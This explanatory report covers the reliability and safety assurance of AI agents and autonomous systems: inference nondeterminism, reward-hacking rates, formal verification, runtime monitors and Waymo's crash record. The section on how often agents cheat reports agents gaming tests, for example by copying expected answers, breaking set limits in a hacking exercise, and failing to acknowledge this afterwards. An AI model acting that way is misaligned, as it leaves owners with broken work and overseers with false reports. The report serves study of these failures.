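The study acknowledges several limits. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. Each benchmark was run with a single scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might have given quite different results. The choice of measures is partly subjective. The newest model in the study, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May 2026, and all three companies have released newer models since.

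### Why identical requests get different answers

Language models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same request often produces different text even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token and the text should therefore be identical every time.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a sum can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, 2025) argues that a graphics processor running a language model gives exactly the same output if it receives exactly the same set of requests. It therefore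 considers it mostly wrong, for language models, to attribute the differences to the processor doing many sums in parallel and combining them in whatever order they finish, which is a common explanation.

A model can answer the same request differently depending on how many other requests the server is handling. The server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, which is larger when the server is busier. To save time, the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches, which slightly changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one ranks higher. Every later token depends on that one, so the rest of the answer can differ too.

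He sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. He then rewrote parts of the software to do the sums in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses came out the same.

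Engineers can therefore remove this source of variation, but the software then runs more slowly. In a speed test with a smaller model, the ordinary software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version 55 and an improved one 42. Anyone who runs their own model can choose the slower, repeatable software, while customers of a closed model have to rely on the company that runs it. Even a repeatable system may give different results on different hardware or after a software update.

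It is unclear how much of the variation in the Princeton study comes from rounding. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but customers can't change it on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models ran at their makers' default settings, so some of their variation may come from random choice. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that testing the other models at temperature 0 may make agents look more reliable than they are in practice, where a higher setting sometimes improves accuracy.

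Repeatability helps in reconstructing what an agent did, but it is of little help in predicting its behaviour. An agent on perfectly repeatable software can still answer "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" differently. It will also behave differently if a web page has changed since the last run.

### Forecasting from the task

Someone with records of an agent's past runs could use a task's demands to predict whether the agent will succeed. These demands include how many steps the task takes, how much arithmetic it involves and how obscure the facts are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, proposed this kind of forecast, with winding roads and fog as the demands on a driverless car. Rabanser and colleagues instead used the agent's own confidence, because ordinary customers can't see inside a closed model.

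A little information about a task can help predict whether an agent will succeed. GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, from one or two steps up to six or more. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks, 60% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A forecaster who knows only the overall average of 60% has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. One who knows each task's level and the success rate at that level has expected errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.21, which average 0.18. Knowing the level removes a quarter of the error, and a finer description of the task might remove more.

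Agents become less accurate as the GAIA levels rise, but their consistency does not follow a single pattern. Some models became steadily more consistent as tasks got harder, probably because they failed every time, while others became steadily less consistent. Neither group varied most on medium tasks, as would be expected if agents nearly always passed the easy tasks and nearly always failed the hard ones. Forecasters therefore need separate records for each model.

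Those records also go out of date. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) advises retesting the affected parts whenever someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool. A company that switches to a better model may raise its average success rate but lose much of what it knew about which tasks fail.

### How often agents cheat

An agent can also reach the expected result in a way its owner would have forbidden, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might find the file of expected answers and copy them into the program, so that it passes its tests but still doesn't work. An owner who checks only the test results would count that run as a success.

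In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published the rates at which agents built on 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios, puts Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rate, 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The choice of model can change the rate by a factor of almost 80, and two models from the same company can differ by a factor of about eight.

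The rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is the lowest rate on the benchmark, but nearly three times Gray Swan's figure for the same model. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, an earlier and much smaller test, also found that the behaviour depended strongly on the wording of the prompt. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, so their rates in ordinary use may be different.

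The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models for cheating and found it in every one. Each model, acting as an agent, had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice computer system, and going outside the set limits counted as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With that many runs, chance alone could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models.

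Asking an agent afterwards doesn't settle whether it cheated, so an owner who wants to know how it got its result has to look at its actions. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules.

### From a rate to a single run

Even at a cheating rate of 0.8% per run, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 runs is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%, if the runs are independent. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is over 98%. An owner with thousands of runs a month can use such a rate to forecast roughly how many will involve cheating, provided that the work resembles the test.

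The forecast for one run is much weaker, because the rate is an average over scenarios. An agent averages 0.8% whether it cheats 0.8% of the time in all 25 scenarios or 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the published rate is too low by a factor of 25 for an owner who uses the agent only in that one scenario, and too high for an owner who never uses it there.

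An average also doesn't show how severe the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. In their τ-bench runs, severe violations were rare, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Multiplying error rates together is also risky, because it assumes that agents fail independently. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 10% of tasks, and a second agent that checks its work misses 10% of mistakes. If their failures are independent, mistakes will get through on only 1% of tasks. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. In the worst case, the second agent misses every mistake the first one makes, and the rate stays at 10%.

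## Can an autonomous system be proved safe before it is used?

Engineers can prove some properties of some autonomous systems before anyone uses them. In *formal verification*, they prove mathematically that a system's code, or a model of the system, meets its specification. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases tried, a proof covers every case the model allows. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs for particular programs. The harder problems are making the model match the machine and its surroundings, and writing down what "safe" means.

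### Model checking

In *model checking*, a computer works through every situation that a model can reach. For example, a cleaning robot might work in an office with one corridor and one room, which it must never enter while somebody is inside. The robot checks the room from the corridor, enters if it is empty, cleans, leaves and starts again. The robot is always either waiting in the corridor, cleared to enter, or inside, and the room is either empty of people or occupied, so the model has 3 × 2 = 6 states.

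The model also lists the possible moves between states. Either the robot takes its next step, or a person walks in or out. Starting with the robot waiting and the room empty, the checker tries every move, then every move after that, and soon finds this sequence:

1. The robot looks, finds the room empty and is cleared to enter.
2. A person walks in.
3. The robot enters an occupied room.

Such a sequence, called a counterexample, shows the engineer exactly how the rule can fail. If the gap between looking and entering lasts a fifth of a second, testers might never see the failure.

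The engineer could have the robot lock the door in the same step that it finds the room empty, and unlock it when it leaves. The checker can then reach only four states: waiting with the room empty, waiting with it occupied, cleared with it empty, and inside with nobody else there. No move from any of these states breaks the rule, and every move leads to one of the same four, so the proof covers runs of any length.

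Models quickly become unwieldy as rooms are added. With 10 rooms, the robot can be in 21 conditions (waiting, cleared for one of the 10 rooms, or inside one of them), and there are 2¹⁰ patterns of occupied rooms. Multiplying these gives 21,504 states, and 20 rooms give about 43 million. Engineers therefore leave out details that seem irrelevant, and the check can't find an error in anything they left out.

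The proof also assumes that the sensor never misses a person, that the lock holds and that the room has no second door. But the sensor would miss someone crouching behind a desk. The engineer can model this by adding a move in which the robot looks into an occupied room and is cleared to enter anyway. The checker then finds a violation despite the lock. The earlier proof is still valid, but it shows only that the robot never enters an occupied room if the sensor, the lock and the floor plan are as described.

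A robot that stayed in the corridor forever would also obey the rule, but it would never clean the room. Engineers therefore distinguish safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Even the robot with the lock might never clean the room if someone is there every time it looks.

### Verifying the choice instead of the outcome

Assumptions about the outside world are often the weakest part of such a proof. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that handles these assumptions separately from the machine's choices. The method suits systems that combine a control system for continuous matters, such as steering and thrust, with a decision-making program that uses explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is an entry in the program's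 data, such as "this square is empty", and it may be false.

The change shows in the property that they check:

$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad} \quad \text{becomes} \quad \Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\text{bad}$$

The symbol □ means "at every future moment", ¬ means "not", and **B** means "the program believes that". The formula on the left means that nothing bad ever happens, and the one on the right means that the program always believes that nothing bad is happening. Dennis and colleagues want to show that the program never deliberately chooses an option that it believes to be unsafe.

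In one of the researchers' scenarios, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried by an earthquake. It picks an unsearched square, moves there and reads its sensors. Whenever the program tested for a visible person, the checker explored both possible results, instead of relying on a model of rubble, dust or cameras. The checker ran the actual program, which is slower than checking a simplified copy but avoids mistakes in the copying.

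The checker proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It also proved that a robot that never believes it sees anyone will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares. Neither result guarantees that the robot will find anybody. To prove that, the researchers also assumed that the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person might crawl from an unsearched square into one the robot has already searched.

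A fire chief could judge whether those three assumptions are realistic without reading any code. The method also matches how people often judge a human operator, by asking whether the operator chose sensibly given the information available. But a robot with a dead camera would pass the check even though it would conclude that all nine squares were empty and leave the person under the rubble. Dennis and colleagues accept this, and say that their guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its effects. The method also requires beliefs that a checker can inspect, which rules out a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

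### NASA's Remote Agent

Remote Agent was experimental software that controlled Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched in October 1998. One component made a plan from the mission's goals, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plan. The Executive ran several tasks at once, which could interfere with one another.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used a model checker called SPIN on part of the Executive in 1997. They spent about 12 person-weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, then about a week checking it. They found five errors, one of which only made the program less efficient by running some code twice. The programmers thought they would probably not have found the errors otherwise.

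One error resembled the cleaning robot's. A background task was supposed to sleep until something changed on the spacecraft. Before sleeping, it checked a counter to make sure it had not missed a change. If a change came after the check but before the sleep, the task missed it and went to sleep. The analysts suggested making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. By the next morning it had achieved 70% of its objectives, but then the Executive stopped because of a deadlock, in which two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was another gap between a check and a wait, in a different part of the code. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced the deadlock, because it depended on very unlikely timing.

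The 1997 analysis missed this error because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis ended. The analysts' job had also been to evaluate the method, and they didn't have the resources to check the whole Executive. After the failure, they set out to find the error without help from the flight team. They received the code on a Friday, picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and by Sunday morning had a model that reproduced the deadlock. It helped that they knew something had failed and roughly where, which they could not have known before the flight. Some of them also recognized the pattern from 1997.

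The fault was in ordinary code for coordinating tasks, not in the planning that made Remote Agent autonomous. The flight team found the cause the same day and achieved the remaining objectives that Friday. They also wrote a correction, but it was not sent because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network has no list of rules to go through, so researchers usually prove something narrower about it, called local robustness. This means that the network's answer for a particular input stays the same under any small change to that input. For an image $x_0$ to which the network gives the label *c*, the property is:

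$$\text{if } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i, \text{ then } \text{label}(x) = c$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel *i* in the altered image, and *ε* is the largest change allowed. If *ε* is 2/255, each value can rise or fall by up to two steps on the usual 255-step scale. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so it has 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, variants, which is too many to test.

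A verifier can prove that a neural network meets a specification by calculating bounds on its outputs. For example, a tiny network might take an input *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 and have two neurons. The first outputs *x* − 0.5 and the second outputs 0.5 − *x*, except that each outputs 0 when its result would be negative. Each output lies between 0 and 0.1, so their sum can't exceed 0.2. If the specification requires a sum below 0.15, this bound is too loose to prove it. The verifier can then split the input range at 0.5. The first neuron outputs 0 in the lower half and the second outputs 0 in the upper half, so the sum is at most 0.1 in both, which proves that the network meets the specification.

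Splitting is also why verification takes longer on larger networks. Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases. Networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, have 300 neurons each, so the worst case is 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate nearly all of these in practice, but not for every network. A small network can encode 3-SAT, a famously hard type of logic puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

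An annual competition tests programs that verify neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 3,373 problems in the main track, each with a time limit. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, came second with 3,108. The main track grew from 16 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) to 24 in the 2026 edition.

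The 94% is the share of questions that the program could answer, not the share of networks that were safe. It also depends on which problems the participants propose and vote for. Results on individual sets are more informative:

- On an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, though some of them let only a single pixel vary.
- On vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, it solved 123 of 200 problems. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200.
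- On networks that recognize traffic signs, it found a counterexample in 36 of 45 cases, and no program proved that the answer was stable in any of them.
- On networks that recognize objects from a robot's camera, it proved 93 of 100 properties, but these covered camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organizers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that another program can check. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and computers don't use it.

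A network can be locally robust and still give the wrong answer. If it mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a verifier might prove that the network will make the same mistake however the pixels change within the allowed range.

### What the proofs leave out

Even if engineers could verify every component of an autonomous vehicle, they might not be able to prove that the whole vehicle was safe. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that much of the difficulty is in the specification. People expect a driver to behave reasonably, but "reasonably" is very hard to turn into a list of requirements. A company could instead require fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Engineers would then have to work out how well the sensors, brakes and decision-making software must perform,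 and show that together they meet the target. Relying on statistical evidence would mean running unverified cars for a long time.

Even a simple rule can be hard to verify from end to end. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. Engineers can analyse the braking with physics and the decision to brake with a model checker. But to prove that the car will see every pedestrian, they would need a precise definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and if they had one, they would have little need to train a neural network to recognise pedestrians. The lack of such a definition is probably the hardest obstacle to overcome. Proofs of local robustness avoid it by starting from particular images that people have already labelled.

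A model of the environment is also limited to what its designers thought of. And some requirements depend on the social setting. A care robot may correctly detect that a patient needs help, but this doesn't settle whether it should encourage a reluctant patient or fetch someone else. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) concludes that an argument for a system's safety is useful only in its intended context. The proof about the cleaning robot might be good enough for an office, but not for a nursery, where children often hide behind furniture.

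### Proofs written by AI

AI can reduce the work of writing proofs, which has been one of the main obstacles to verification. Researchers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), they wrote more than 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of code. Their simplest specification was only about 3,000 lines long.

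*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code proved the correctness of part of a compiler, a program that translates other programs from one language into another. The researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the proofs, but wrote none of the formal proof directly. A separate program checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

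Compilers are easier to specify than the software that drives a car. A compiler is correct if the translated program does the same thing as the original, and a mathematician can define both programs exactly. A specification for driving software has to cover pedestrians, who are much harder to define exactly.

AI could still prevent failures like Remote Agent's by making proofs easier to produce. The analysts in 1997 lacked the resources to check the whole Executive, and the programmers kept adding code afterwards. An AI could check all the code and update the proofs after every change. But its proofs would not correct a false assumption about a sensor or reveal what the engineers had forgotten to specify. People would still need to read the specification to know what the AI had proved.

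### Limiting behaviour instead of predicting it

Perhaps engineers don't need to foresee what an autonomous system will do, as long as something simpler keeps it within limits. A *runtime monitor* checks a system as it runs and overrides it when it exceeds those limits. Engineers can verify the monitor without verifying the planner, as with the delivery robot's 6 km/h speed cap. NASA had a cruder safeguard for Remote Agent, a single command that could switch off the whole experiment.

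A monitor for a delivery robot might check that the robot can always stop in time:

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *t* its reaction time, *a* its braking rate and *d* the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the planner's speed is too high, the monitor reduces it. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, braking of 1 m/s² and a person one metre ahead, the highest safe speed is about 4.1 km/h.

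The guarantee slows the robot because it has to hold in the worst conditions. If wet leaves can halve the braking rate and the robot can't detect them, the monitor must always use the lower rate, which reduces the speed limit to about 3.1 km/h. A kilometre of crowded pavement then takes 19 minutes instead of 14 or 15, even in dry weather. A sensor that detected wet leaves could recover some of the lost time, but the proof would then depend on that sensor.

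Training a neural network so that verifiers can prove its answers stable can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers that other researchers had trained this way. One trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and its answer was both correct and provably stable for 66.0%. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8/255, those figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

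Engineers can also restrict a system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to operate in, so that they have fewer conditions to verify. A delivery robot that stays indoors when it snows doesn't need to be proved safe for deliveries in snow, but it makes no deliveries on snowy days. It still needs some way to cope if snow starts while it is out. Leahy and colleagues consider such domains a useful idea for roads, which are fairly structured, and want researchers to extend it to places such as people's homes.

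Regulators could also assess an autonomous system in parts, asking for different evidence about each. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes treating a system as three layers and working out how to certify each one. In a car, one layer might handle steering and braking, another might follow the traffic rules, and another might decide when to break a rule, for example by briefly driving on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. But Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards did little or nothing to address autonomy or uncertainty, and that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check.

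Limits don't remove the need for judgement. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes are getting weaker, but as Leahy and colleagues point out, it can't decide whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Designers have to choose a response in advance, and it may not suit the situation. Stopping, for example, is usually safe on a pavement but not on a railway crossing. If the monitor relies on the same camera as the planner, both may miss the same pedestrian. A monitor also only checks for harms somebody thought to list, so one that checks stopping distances won't prevent a delivery robot from leaving a parcel on a wheelchair ramp.

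## Can testing and operating experience take the place of proof?

Testing and operating experience can show that an autonomous system seldom causes common kinds of harm, such as minor injuries on the road. Showing the same for rare harms, such as deaths, takes far longer. A record of safe operation reflects how the whole machine has dealt with things that a proof leaves out, such as dirty cameras and impatient cyclists. But people can rely on it for future trips only if the conditions, the software and the machine's behaviour stay much the same.

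### How many safe miles are enough

Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of a fatal failure on every mile, and what happens on one mile doesn't affect the next. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in a million, the car has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure, so a clean million miles is weak evidence that it is any safer than that. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need a distance so long that a car with rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of completing it cleanly. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives:

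$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a rate of one in a million, that is three million miles.

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries were much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

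The 275 million miles is a minimum that applies only if nobody dies. A car five times safer than the average driver would still have about a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance. If one person died, the car would need to reach about 435 million miles in total without a second death. Small improvements take even longer to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car that caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer, which would take their fleet about 500 years.

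### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem earlier, with much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flying hour. Such a strict target is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But at this target, 3/*p* is three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft.

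Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on how a real program improved as each fault was corrected. Its chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years.

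Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing improves a program more and more slowly because it tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. Later faults take longer to find, and correcting them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and the only way to rule that out seems to be another long period without failures.

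However, a system can be judged on more than its safe miles. In the mailing-list message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues points out that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Suppose a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought the lower rate 10% likely should now think it 47% likely. Starting confidence of 50% should rise to 89%, and 90% should rise to 99%.

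Proofs about components can justify a higher starting figure, so the miles are more useful when added to proof than when used in place of it. A sceptic can still dispute the starting figure, even after 100 million miles.

### The record of driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the most detailed record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo had reported the same reduction in its data to the end of 2025, after about 170 million miles.

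Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It estimates the human rate from police reports and mileage in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment makes the reduction larger, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

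The choice of unit can also distort the comparison. In an example from Waymo's explanation of its method, two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashed once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as the human drivers if compared with the first figure. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both groups.

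The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, published an independent comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. These figures are based on 64 crashes and on the researchers' judgement of what a person would have reported.

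The institute also criticizes the federal reporting system because companies must report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

The human benchmark may not be fair. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot) that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a driverless car could beat it and still drive worse than someone sober and attentive. But if driverless cars replace the usual mix of drivers, the average is the right comparison for estimating how many crashes they prevent.

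Individual crash reports give a better idea of what the cars do wrong. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes, from August 2025 to March 2026, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Most of Waymo's possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In one case, a routing error sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver going round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. These accounts come mostly from Waymo, but they fit its crash statistics. The company reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and only 48% fewer rear-end ones.

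It is too early to compare death rates, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to do so in the areas where it operates. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. Tucson.com's *Data* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo may not have been to blame, but the national death rate includes deaths regardless of blame. Even if there have been no others, the cars would need about 435 million miles to pass Kalra and Paddock's test. The test also suits Waymo poorly because the national rate includes country roads and freeways, where Waymo has driven little.

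Waymo reports about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 expected at the human rate. This makes it likely that its cars also cause fewer deaths, though it doesn't show how many fewer.

### Floods, roadworks and software updates

The 3/*p* calculation assumes that each mile is an independent sample of the same conditions. A fleet that keeps driving the same dry streets accumulates miles much faster than it encounters new situations. Its cars also share their software, so one flaw can affect all of them at once when the weather changes.

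Two recalls in 2026, and a separate one over stopped school buses, concerned situations that Waymo's cars mishandled in service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems. That day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could operate if there was a higher risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. It used weather-related controls and map changes while it worked on a permanent remedy.

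The other recall, which covered 3,871 systems, concerned freeways. According to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a car could enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed software to detect and avoid such zones.

Cars with these defects can still have an excellent average injury rate, because floods and closed freeway lanes make up a tiny share of driving. In the flood, the car detected the water and then made the wrong choice, so better detection would not have been enough. Both interim remedies shrink the operational design domain, which keeps the cars away from a known danger but does not show that the software can handle it.

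A good record in one place may also be a poor guide to performance in another. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers had no way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in a different one. The five areas in Waymo's data get little snow, but in July 2026 the company said it would soon start driving without a human specialist in Denver, where snow is common. Its 271 million miles are good evidence about how its cars will treat pedestrians in Denver in September, but much weaker evidence about how they will handle icy junctions there in January.

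Software updates cause a similar problem, because Waymo's totals combine many versions. Suppose a company updates its software every month and drives four million miles a week, which is roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026. Each version then covers about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes over that distance, and cars with Waymo's average rate would have about 12, so a month is long enough to notice an update that makes the cars as dangerous as the average driver. But human drivers would cause only about 0.2 deaths, so a month without a death is almost no evidence about the new version's risk of fatal crashes.

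After a software update, the company has to decide how much of the old driving record still applies. An update that only changes the spoken announcements doesn't justify discarding the whole record, but it would be reckless to keep relying on all of it after a change to how the car responds to cyclists. Waymo says it assesses each new version against set criteria before release, then uses the road record to check whether those assessments were sound.

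### Simulation and the search for failures

Simulation lets engineers test software over far more miles than real cars could drive, and repeat dangerous situations without hurting anyone. Waymo used it to reconstruct fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Because the test included only crashes that people had failed to avoid, it couldn't reveal situations that people handle easily and the software doesn't, such as a freeway lane closed with cones.

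Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster, cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the test set-up then mattered more. The set-up includes the program that generates the inputs and the rule for judging whether each response was correct. If every puddle in a simulator is shallow, a car can drive a billion virtual miles without revealing the flood defect.

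Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. In *falsification*, engineers instead search for scenarios that make the system fail. Suppose a simulated child steps into the road, and the score is the distance between the car and the child when the car stops. In the first run, the car stops four metres short. The search program makes the road wetter, and the gap shrinks to 1.5 metres. It then has the child step out slightly later, and the car hits the child. The search took only three runs because the program used each score to tell which changes made things worse. A realistic search varies more details and takes many more runs, but it can find a rare failure much sooner than random driving would.

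The failed run gives engineers a specific sequence to correct, as a model checker's counterexample does. Falsification can also test a whole system, including neural networks that are too large to verify. But the search tries only some of the possible scenarios, so finding no failures doesn't prove there are none. It may also produce crashes that nobody could avoid, for example by putting the child one metre in front of the car. Waymo compares its software's collision avoidance with that of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the hazard, which is one way to separate bad driving from unavoidable crashes.

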